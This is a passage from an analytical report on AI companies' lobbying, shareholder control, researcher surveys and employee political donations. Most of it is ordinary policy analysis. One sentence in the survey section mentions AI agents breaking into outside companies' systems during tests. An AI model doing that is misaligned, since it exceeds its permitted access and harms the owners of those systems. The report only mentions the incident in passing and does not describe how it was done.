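Each extra $10,000 in donations went with a return 0.074 percentage points lower. For the median donor, a company worth $1.8 billion, that is a loss of about $1.33 million, or 133 times the donation. A $10,000 donation can't plausibly do that much damage. Aggarwal and colleagues treat donations as a symptom of poor management, since donors also had more spare cash, spent less on research and made worse acquisitions. To get closer to cause and effect, they used each company's 1992 donations to predict its later ones, and the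 link with returns was still negative. But a company that was badly run in 1992 may have stayed that way, so this doesn't settle whether donations themselves lower returns.

Coates (2012), in *Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United*, found that nearly every S&P 500 company in regulated or government-dependent industries was politically active, and that this activity had no relationship with company value. In most other industries, politically active companies gave shareholders less power and were worth less than inactive ones. Managers may have had their own reasons for getting involved, since 11% of the chief executives in office in 2000 who had retired by 2011 went on to political positions.

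The *Citizens United* ruling was close to a natural experiment for Coates. Lobbying and corporate PAC giving jumped after the ruling, and companies that had been politically active in 2008 were worth less in 2010 than the others. Public Citizen, citing Coates's research, reported that the politically active companies' ratio of share price to book value was 24% lower than that of other firms in the same industry.

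A working paper by Albuquerque, Lei and colleagues (2019) suggests a different reading of the same event. When the court announced its ruling, politically connected companies lost about $6.9 million in value per connection relative to other companies. The ruling gave every company a new way to seek influence, which would make existing connections less of an advantage. If that explains the loss, the connections had been worth having.

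Studies of lobbying, which is most of what AI companies do in Washington, disagree too:

- **The Abramoff scandal.** Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014), in *The Corporate Value of (Corrupt) Lobbying*, used the day in January 2006 when the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribery, which damaged lobbyists' influence generally. A company that had spent $100,000 more on lobbying over the previous three years lost about $1.3 million in value, so investors apparently thought lobbying had been paying off. Some of the payoff may have come from unethical practices.
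- **Legislators who change committee.** Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina (2026), in *Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying*, noticed that companies follow legislators they have long funded into new policy areas. This let them isolate changes in lobbying that had little to do with how the business was going. Lobbying 10% more raised sales by about 1.1% and capital spending by 1.4%.
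- **Firms that lobby and firms that don't.** Lee and Lincoln (2020), in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, tried to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between the two groups, and found that lobbying went with lower company value.

Higher sales don't necessarily make the owners richer, so the last two results could both be right.

Close elections should give a cleaner test, because luck largely decides who wins them. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, compared companies that had funded the winners of close special elections to Congress with those that had funded the losers, and found a gap of 1.7% to 6.8% of company value. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch made the same kind of comparison across nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, and found no gap. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they rule out any benefit above 0.3% of a company's value for each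 extra winner it had backed. The larger study deserves more weight, since special elections are rare. But 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion is $3 billion, so the study can't rule out a very good return on a contribution of a few thousand dollars.

Owners and managers conflict most clearly over rules that govern managers. In *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025), Du, Huang and colleagues collected more than 6,000 comment letters on 25 SEC rules about how companies are run. Over 95% of the letters from public companies took management's side, compared with 23% of those from institutional investors. The SEC was also more likely to cite letters from companies than letters from academics, and more likely to change its rules to suit the companies.

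When the SEC cited a company's letter in connection with a change that favoured managers, the company's shares fell by 0.7% over three days relative to the market. Shares in companies whose letters the SEC hadn't cited rose by the same amount. AI safety laws don't affect a chief executive's job security, so this result is less relevant to them than to whether companies should have to disclose their lobbying.

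None of this research is a good guide to what AI companies are doing now. Only one company in any year of Aggarwal and colleagues' sample gave more than $4.7 million. Applied literally, their estimate implies that a $40 million gift would cut the donor's return by almost 300 percentage points, which is impossible. Coates's distinction between lightly and heavily regulated industries may be more useful. Five years ago AI would have been among the lightly regulated industries, where political activity looked like waste. The industry now has to deal with export controls, state safety laws and military contracts, and a company that stayed out of politics would be taking a risk.

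Coates has also answered Copland's point about the small sums. Some studies find that political activity raises returns by several per cent a year and others find that it does harm, but Coates argues that either effect would be large enough for investors to need to know about it. When Coates made this argument, the SEC had already dropped disclosure from its agenda, though more than 600,000 people had written in favour of a rule requiring it. Since late 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the SEC from completing such a rule.

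### Who holds the votes

Shareholders elect the board, but at most of the big AI companies they can't replace directors whose lobbying they dislike. The figures below for Alphabet, Nvidia and OpenAI are from 2025.

| Company | Who holds the power | Can outside investors outvote the insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares | No |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half the votes | No |
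| Microsoft | One vote per share; index fund managers are the largest holders | Yes |
| Nvidia | One vote per share; Jensen Huang owns less than 4% | Yes |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | No |
| Anthropic | A trust controls who sits on the board, and the founders planned to hold extra votes | Not on who runs the company |

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares. At Meta, Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and those sold to the public carry one. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company strengthened this arrangement in October with a new class of stock, which would let him sell shares to pay a possible $12 billion California wealth tax without giving up control. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling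 shares before he lost his majority. Meta therefore had no urgent need to protect his control while raising money, and his tax bill probably mattered more.

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. After the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation's power comes from its right to appoint and remove directors, so Microsoft couldn't change OpenAI's position on a bill by voting its larger stake.

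On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. In August, The Information had reported that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for Amodei and the other co-founders, who had never had them before, partly to insulate them from outside shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to protect the company's mission, controls who sits on the board. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that the extra votes and the trust's power over the board keep control with the founders and the trust, however much stock other investors buy.

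Anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares had at least some warning, because the company had already announced its gifts to Public First Action and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names it as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's main business has the same legal form. A shareholder in either would find it harder to argue that directors had done wrong by supporting a law that cost the company money.

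### How to read a shareholder vote

Investors can also file a shareholder proposal, which is usually only advice to the board. At a company that insiders control, the published vote result understates support among the other shareholders.

In a hypothetical company, insiders hold 60 of every 100 votes and all vote against a proposal. It receives 20 votes in favour, so the company reports 20% support, although half of the 40 outside votes backed it. Even if every outsider had voted in favour, the reported figure would have been only 40%. When all insiders vote against a proposal, outside support is the published percentage divided by the outsiders' share of the votes cast.

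Meta's May 2026 meeting shows how large the difference can be. *Meta AGM Results*, a post by a blogger who writes as Mr. CorpGov, recalculated each result assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares with the board. Zuckerberg holds 61% of the total votes, but he accounted for about 69% of the votes cast because many other shareholders didn't vote.

| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | All votes | Without Zuckerberg's votes |
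|---|---|---|
| Hold an annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% |

Outside investors overwhelmingly wanted more power over Meta, but only a third supported the proposal for a report on AI data, and about a fifth supported the one on chatbots. Both proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. Neither was about Meta's lobbying, and an investor could support stricter AI laws but think another company report would be useless. Still, these votes are some of the best evidence available of what investors want on AI, and they don't suggest that Zuckerberg is outvoting a majority of them.

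At Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder, a similar proposal on the data used to train AI received about 36% of the vote in December 2024, close to the figure for Meta's outside investors.

The proposal that Meta publish vote results by share class would have made the blogger's arithmetic unnecessary. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026), who invests on behalf of a college savings scheme, wrote to other shareholders asking them to support it, and Boardroom Alpha lists a fund run by the asset manager Schroders as a co-filer. Meta's board opposed the proposal.

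Zuckerberg's votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the rules in force for the 2026 meeting, a company could leave out a proposal that had received less than 5% the first time, 15% the second time or 25% after that. Outsiders cast about 31% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal needs nearly half of those votes to reach 15% and about four in five to reach 25%. The AI data proposal received 9.93% at an earlier meeting, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page in a database that investors use to track such votes. That was enough for a first vote, but 10.2% on a second would fall short of the required 15%, so Meta could leave the proposal out next time.

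### Why lobbying rarely reaches the ballot

None of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta that year was about lobbying, although Meta spends more on lobbying than any other technology company. The 2023 ballot included a lobbying proposal. Investors may have lost interest, the sponsors may have settled with the company, or Meta may have left a proposal off the ballot.

The SEC has made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals from the ballot. Companies may exclude proposals that concern "ordinary business", but the SEC's staff had usually made an exception for political spending because it raises wider policy questions. In February 2025 the staff went back to asking whether an issue is significant for the particular company, which is a harder test for a proposal to pass. That November they announced that they would stop giving their view on most requests to exclude proposals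 until the end of September 2026. A company could decide for itself and risk a lawsuit from the proposal's sponsor.

In an October 2025 speech, SEC chairman Paul Atkins questioned whether non-binding proposals are a proper subject for a shareholder vote under the law of Delaware, where most large companies are incorporated. If courts agreed, shareholders would lose their main way to formally raise concerns about lobbying.

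The largest investors might not miss it. Copland found that in 2012 the seven biggest mutual fund families supported fewer than 4% of proposals for companies to disclose their political spending. They haven't become more sympathetic since. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock supported about 4% of the environmental and social proposals it considered worldwide, and Vanguard supported none of those at American companies. Lobbying disclosure proposals usually count as social.

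Big investors can influence managers without voting against them, for example in private meetings. After an investment firm takes a large stake in a company, the company's PAC tends to give to more of the politicians that the firm's own PAC supports. Even if this reflects the firm's influence as a shareholder, the savers whose money it invests had no part in choosing those politicians.

Directors don't seem to lose votes over their politics either. Marc Andreessen, one of the largest personal donors to Leading the Future, sits on Meta's board and received 87% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg.

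### What would an investor who owns everything want?

Most people who invest in AI companies do so through funds that also own hundreds of other businesses. Copland quotes the law professor Larry Ribstein, who thought that diversified shareholders "would prefer that business views be heard". Ribstein's claim is plausible for a rule that burdens every company, such as a complicated tax form.

AI policy often moves money from one company to another. Music publishers want AI developers to pay for training on their songs. Microsoft backed a bill that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Nvidia's Chinese customers. An investor who owns the whole market holds shares in companies on both sides of each dispute, and helps pay for both sets of lobbyists.

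Such an investor should also care about harm that an AI company causes to others. Suppose an AI company makes up 5% of a portfolio, and a safety law would reduce the company's value by 2%, and so the portfolio's by 0.1%. If the law also made a damaging cyberattack less likely, and that raised the expected value of the other 95% by slightly more than 0.1%, the investor would gain overall. Most of the AI company's shareholders would then have good reason to want a law that its managers have good reason to oppose.

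The same reasoning can favour lighter rules. If cheap AI makes every other business more productive, a diversified investor might dislike a law that protects the big labs from new competitors, even if the labs supported it. The more of the market AI companies make up, the closer the investor's interests come to theirs.

Fund managers don't generally vote this way. They tend to judge each proposal by its effect on the company that received it, and a manager who voted to reduce Nvidia's profits for the sake of other companies it holds would risk complaints from clients. Some managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, now let certain clients choose among broad voting policies, such as generally following the company's board or giving more weight to social issues. A client could use these to support more disclosure of lobbying, but not to tell a company which AI laws to support.

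## What do people who work at AI companies want?

Employees have no equivalent of shareholders' yearly vote, and nobody has published a representative survey of what the staff of any frontier lab think about AI regulation. Surveys of AI researchers have reached thousands of people, but most of them work at universities. Federal donation records list only the few lab employees who give money to politicians.

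### What AI researchers told a survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, run by a team at University College London. The team had no list of the profession to sample from, so they collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and, in June 2024, emailed a random 99,516 of them.

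Of the people emailed, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The researchers analysed the 4,260 who finished and ticked a consent box. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started, but only 4.3% of those emailed are in the results. The researchers accept that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly typical.

The bigger problem for studying companies is that 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or government. The paper doesn't report how many worked at a frontier lab, and it could be very few.

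The survey is most useful on the question of training data. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House to let developers train on copyrighted work. Only a quarter of the researchers thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. In industry, 43% chose the strictest option, which would require companies to get the creator's explicit permission. In universities, 47% chose it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So researchers in industry seem to be far from OpenAI and Google's position, although most of them presumably work for other companies.

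Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. It's unclear whether this is a rejection of the narrower liability that Meta and Google have argued for, because "the people who create AI systems" could mean engineers, companies or both, and the question didn't mention the law. The paper doesn't break this answer down by employer.

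The survey provides little evidence about how strictly researchers want AI regulated. Almost everybody agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people, and researchers in firms didn't differ significantly from the rest, but somebody could agree with that and want either strict or light rules. Researchers in firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

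The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). About 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and 3% named a catastrophe such as human extinction. Researchers in firms were a little more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none of them named the environment.

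Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry, and that nearly a quarter of the answers were about what people do with AI after it leaves the lab. The second finding fits the argument that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development, which is roughly Andreessen Horowitz's position. But the question allowed only one worry, so a researcher who worries most about deepfakes may still want outside audits of frontier models.

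According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse, but more disagreed (40%) than agreed (29%) that it should be developed as quickly as possible. They answered before the first reasoning models and two years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, so their opinions may have changed since.

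An older survey gives some idea of how AI researchers' views can change. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them (17%) replied in the autumn of 2019. About 68% wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though the definition of safety research had changed in between. Respondents trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than Facebook to develop AI in the public interest. If their own employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, though the question was hypothetical and answering it committed them to nothing.

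### Surveys closer to the labs

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed in 2025. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. The interviews were about using AI to automate AI research, which 20 of the 25 called one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

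Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if an AI system crosses them. One lab researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another thought any threshold set now would look silly later and might block useful progress. A former lab researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its own research.

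If lab staff in general felt this way, most would support a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 but split over whether the government should have the power to stop a model. That is close to the position Anthropic held in 2025. But seven volunteers are far too few to support a claim about thousands of employees.

The two studies seem to disagree about how worried researchers are, with Field and colleagues finding 80% (20 of 25) and the London team 3%. Most of the gap probably comes from who took part and what they were asked. Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about AI improving itself and asked them about it. The London team asked anybody who had posted a paper to name a single worry, with no prompting.

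Some of the gap may be real, though. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. One also described leaders who raised these risks themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Recruitment and persuasion could both help explain why a lab's employees agree with its executives.

The best figure for technology workers generally comes from a poll on SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* found that 64% of voters who worked in the tech industry supported the bill and 17% opposed it. Support among voters outside the industry was 58% (AIPI 2024, full results), so tech workers were, if anything, slightly more supportive. They were slightly less supportive of one part of the bill, compulsory safety measures for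 advanced models, at 71% compared with 75%.

The poll's sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, campaigns for AI regulation, and voters heard a summary of the arguments before they answered. "Works in tech" may also include someone who runs the computers at a small software firm. The poll is decent evidence that working in technology didn't make Californians hostile to the bill, but it can't show what employees thought at the companies that fought the bill.

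Other surveys have the same weakness. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith (2026) questioned 94 people who build AI products, but recruited them through a paid survey panel and the research team's own contacts. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, is running an anonymous survey open to all staff at six labs. It asks how easily people can raise concerns at work, not which laws they want. Participation is voluntary, and AIWI campaigns against federal pre-emption, so staff who agree with it may be more willing to reply.

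Surveying lab staff properly would be difficult. Outsiders don't have a list of employees to sample from, and a company that has the list may struggle to convince its staff that their answers are confidential. Companies may also resist outside surveys. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

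### Where employees sent their money

Donation records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to agree to an interview. Once a donor has given a federal candidate or committee more than $200, the recipient must report the donor's name and employer. Pho and Waldron (2026) went through the filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The table lists the main gifts they found from staff ranked below chief executive or president.

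| Employer | Recipient | Donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First's super PAC | 5 | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores | 1 | $790,000 |
| Anthropic | Alex Bores's campaign | 45 | $254,000 |
| Anthropic | Scott Wiener's campaign | 34 | about $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC | 2 | $205,000 |
| OpenAI | Dream NYC | 1 | $200,000 |
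| OpenAI | Scott Wiener's campaign | 17 | $93,000 |
| OpenAI | Alex Bores's campaign | 16 | $86,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Public First's super PAC | 1 | $250,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Scott Wiener's campaign | 4 | about $19,000 |

Wiener, a California state senator who was running for Congress in San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

Anthropic's donors backed the same side as their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC. OpenAI's donors went against their president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which spent heavily against Bores, while 16 of his colleagues gave to Bores directly. According to Mission Local, no other OpenAI employee gave nearly as much as Brockman. Sam Altman gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who has introduced an AI security bill, and OpenAI staff gave Warner another $18,000.

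Amodei gave $1 million, the five Anthropic employees gave $2.2 million in total, and the DeepMind engineer gave $250,000. Together, that is about the $3.4 million that Axios reported for Public First's main super PAC between April and June, so seven people supplied nearly all of it.

Direct gifts to candidates are more evenly spread, because federal law limits each donor to $3,500 per candidate per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, totaling more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI staff, totaling more than $300,000. The median Anthropic donor had given $6,500 in all. Even so, the three largest donors had given about $285,000, or a third of the Anthropic staff total, by supporting many candidates.

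The donation records contain some mistakes. Transformer found $17,500 in gifts from a donor listed as an OpenAI employee who had moved to Anthropic in 2024. Some people move between the labs for reasons connected to policy. Jan Leike, one of the five Anthropic donors to Public First, resigned from OpenAI and then publicly criticised it for putting products ahead of safety. Each move like his makes Anthropic's staff look more united and leaves OpenAI with one fewer likely dissenter.

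Anthropic's staff can also give through AnthroPAC, the corporate PAC the company set up in April 2026. It had raised $119,019 by late May. Because each person can give at most $5,000, at least 24 people must have contributed.

### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance is the group most directly opposed to Brockman's network. Democratic organisers founded the super PAC with support from tech workers. It campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, workers' rights and less influence for AI billionaires in elections, and it spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores.

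News reports give two different figures for what it received from OpenAI staff. Mission Local counted two employees and $205,000. WIRED counted seven employees and more than $215,000, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The figures fit together once the sources are separated:

- **Federal filings up to 30 June** name two donors, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, who gave $5,000. This is Mission Local's $205,000.
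- **Guardrails Alliance** told WIRED that two more researchers, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, had given $5,000 each. That brings the total to $215,000 from four people.
- At least three more current employees would appear in later filings, the group added. That makes seven people, and their gifts explain the "more than".

The higher figure is probably right, but it relies partly on the group's own account of gifts that weren't yet public. By either figure, Cerón Uribe gave more than 90% of the money. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and $28,000 directly to three candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

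Fearn reports that Guardrails Alliance had received $741,778 by the end of June, so the two OpenAI employees in the filings supplied 28% of its money. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised about 100 times as much. The donations got attention because OpenAI researchers were funding a campaign against their company's president, not because of what the campaign could do with the money.

### How many employees give?

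Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The 45 who gave to Bores are about 0.8% of the staff, and the five who gave to Public First about 0.1%. Transformer's figures of $880,000 in total and just over $12,500 per donor imply around 70 direct donors across all candidates, or 1.3% of the staff.

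These shares are slightly too low, because Anthropic was smaller when many of the donors gave and the filings omit some small donors. But even if Anthropic had employed half as many people, 70 donors would have been less than 3% of them. OpenAI employs several thousand people, so the 17 who gave to Wiener are well under 1% of its staff.

Many more employees will sign a statement than will donate. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list for a statement on slowing AI development, shows that 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI had signed by 28 July 2026. The Anthropic signers make up about a tenth of the company's staff. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to pace AI development.

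Signing a statement takes little effort, and it is presumably easier for employees when their leaders have signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of their leaders, among the signatories of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A ban is a much bigger request than a set of tools, so the leaders' example can't explain the whole difference.

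### Why donors are a poor sample

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people observed differ from the group they are taken to represent. It is severe here, since an employee has to pass several tests before appearing in a donation record:

- **Money.** Senior researchers at the labs often earn high six-figure salaries, and some earn millions. A receptionist or a junior recruiter is much less likely to have $3,500 to spare.
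- **Legal status.** Only US citizens and permanent residents may give to American campaigns, which excludes the many AI researchers who work on temporary visas.
- **Job security.** The records are public and name the employer. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these are workers with "talent that's hard to replace", who presumably feel safe in their jobs.
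- **Strong opinions.** Most people never give to a candidate. Transformer linked many of the gifts to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good, and many of whose members see advanced AI as a serious risk.

The last test matters most because it is related to the views that the records are supposed to reveal. For example, a lab might have 5,000 employees, of whom 500 think AI could cause a catastrophe and want strict laws. One in ten of those 500 donates. The other 4,500 would mildly prefer lighter rules but don't care enough to donate. The records would show 50 donors for regulation and none against, even though nine in ten employees would prefer lighter rules.

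Anyone at OpenAI who agreed with Brockman also had little reason to donate. His network already had tens of millions of dollars, so another $3,500 would hardly have mattered. A supporter of Bores could reasonably think the same gift would help a campaign facing millions in hostile advertising. The lack of small donors on Brockman's side is therefore weak evidence of how many employees agreed with him.

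Some donors may also have given for reasons other than AI. Wiener was running in San Francisco, where many employees of both labs live, and had a long record on housing. The gifts to Public First and Guardrails Alliance are clearer evidence of views on AI, since both groups campaign mainly on AI regulation, but far fewer people gave to them.

Donation records can't be corrected the way a skewed survey usually is, by giving more weight to the kinds of people it missed, because they contain no information about the opinions of employees who didn't give. They show that seven OpenAI safety researchers disagreed with Brockman strongly enough to spend their own money opposing him in public. That is better evidence of how strongly those people felt than any survey answer, but they may be the only employees who disagreed with him or a small fraction of those who did.

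Amodei and his staff at Anthropic donated to the same causes, but the donations don't show that either influenced the other, because the company has attracted people worried about safety since its founding.

### Employees who are also owners

The labs give staff much of their pay in shares or options, so employees share some interests with outside investors. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share in November 2026, the stock set aside for employees' options and share awards was worth about $232.5 billion. EconoTimes calculates that this averages $43.9 million per employee.

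The typical employee has much less than the average, because early or senior staff hold far more than recent recruits. The calculation also ignores what people must pay to use their options. But for an employee with the average holding, a law that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost about $439,000, which is more than Cerón Uribe gave to all his causes combined. An engineer who would have supported a compulsory delay before releasing new models might reconsider after working out the loss.

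Anthropic's employees also have some power as owners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if employees side with them. Employees can't use this to choose the company's position on a bill, but the founders may need the support of enough of them in a serious dispute.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also presents recursive self-improvement as central to its plans in the filing, and warns that without it the company would fall behind its rivals. So the 533 employees who signed the July statement were asking for the means to slow down something that their own shares depend on. Their equity didn't stop them from speaking up, but they didn't ask for an actual slowdown, which would have cost them more.

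Wealth can also make people more independent. Somebody with several million dollars can afford to donate $200,000, resign or risk annoying the company's president. Shares that an employee hasn't earned yet have the opposite effect, because employees who leave usually lose them.

Researchers may soon be able to test which effect is stronger. Now that Anthropic is public, its employees will be able to sell shares more easily, and those who sell will have less to lose from a law that hurts the company. If equity had been holding back support for strict rules, donations to groups such as Public First should rise among employees who have sold, compared with those who haven't. Donations might also rise because those employees have more cash, so researchers would need to look at which causes they choose as well as how much they give.

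### Workers missing from the evidence

Nearly everyone in these studies and records does technical work. The London and 2019 surveys started from lists of people who had published papers, so they would have missed a lab's sales staff, lawyers and customer support workers, unless they also did research. Sales staff might well have different views on regulation, because they hear customers' complaints about compliance directly and some of their pay may depend on a model coming out on time.

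Data labellers, who write and grade the examples used to train models, are almost entirely absent. Many work for outside contractors, so a donation record wouldn't connect them to the lab, and many live abroad and can't legally donate. Their main concerns may be pay, job security and exposure to disturbing material, and state laws on frontier models don't address these. Guardrails Alliance includes workers' rights in its programme, but its known OpenAI donors are researchers.

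A much larger group works at the companies that buy AI. Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* surveyed 2,900 full-time workers in the United Kingdom in 2026 and found that 58% were optimistic about AI at work, while 61% felt overwhelmed by the pace of change. Those feelings don't clearly imply support for any particular bill. Laws on audits of frontier models would affect these workers only indirectly. These workers might care more about a bill like the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make American employers report layoffs caused by AI.

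## When workers object, do companies change what they ask for?

Staff protests have led AI companies to drop contracts and rewrite their own rules. Cases where a protest clearly changed a company's position on a law are much harder to find.

### Where workers' leverage comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that managers take complaints more seriously when leaving is a real option. AI researchers can leave easily because rival labs compete to hire them.

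After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within a week. Fortune (2023) attributes the outcome to the threat of a "brain drain", which Microsoft made credible by guaranteeing a job to anyone who left. But the employees were trying to keep their chief executive and had the support of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so the episode doesn't show how they would fare if they opposed a chief executive. Nobody at a frontier lab is known to have organised a similar threat over lobbying.

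Resignations can also cost a company the people most likely to object. In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, both left. A policy researcher, Gretchen Krueger, left too and criticised the company when she did, according to Fortune (2024). Three months later OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047. The departures embarrassed the company, but they also meant that some of its strongest internal critics were gone when it chose its position.

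Researchers may lose some of this leverage as AI takes over their work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab that can automate its research loses less when researchers resign, though it may depend even more on the few people who can check the results.

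Companies also depend on employees to fund their corporate PACs. Zhao Li, the New York University researcher who commented on the labs' donors, studied this in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (2018). Companies use their PACs to stay on good terms with powerful politicians in both parties. Li found that employees give less when the PAC supports the party they oppose, so managers have to choose between courting the most useful politicians and keeping their donors. This may help explain why many corporate PACs give far less than the law allows.

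Li's finding applies to the choice of candidates, not to company positions on bills or money that comes from the company itself. By late May 2026, AnthroPAC had raised about 0.3% of what Anthropic gave Public First Action from its own funds. OpenAI had no PAC at that point, so its staff had no PAC donations to withhold.

Companies can also use their workers' political influence. For *Politics at Work* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed workers and managers and found that about a quarter of American workers had received political messages or requests from their employer, such as a suggestion to contact Congress about a bill. Workers were more likely to go along if they feared for their jobs or thought managers could see who had taken part. A letter from employees that agrees with management may therefore be part of the company's own lobbying. To tell whether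 it is, it helps to know who wrote and circulated the letter and whether it asked for anything management didn't want.

### Protests about contracts

Google employees won the best-known of these disputes in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter asking Google to cancel its part in the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

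Google kept the right to do other military work, so the signers didn't get everything they wanted. Google also had reasons to give in besides the staff's objections. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, which is very little for Google, and the press coverage was bad, though most of that coverage existed because the staff had objected. Later that year, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with its new principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

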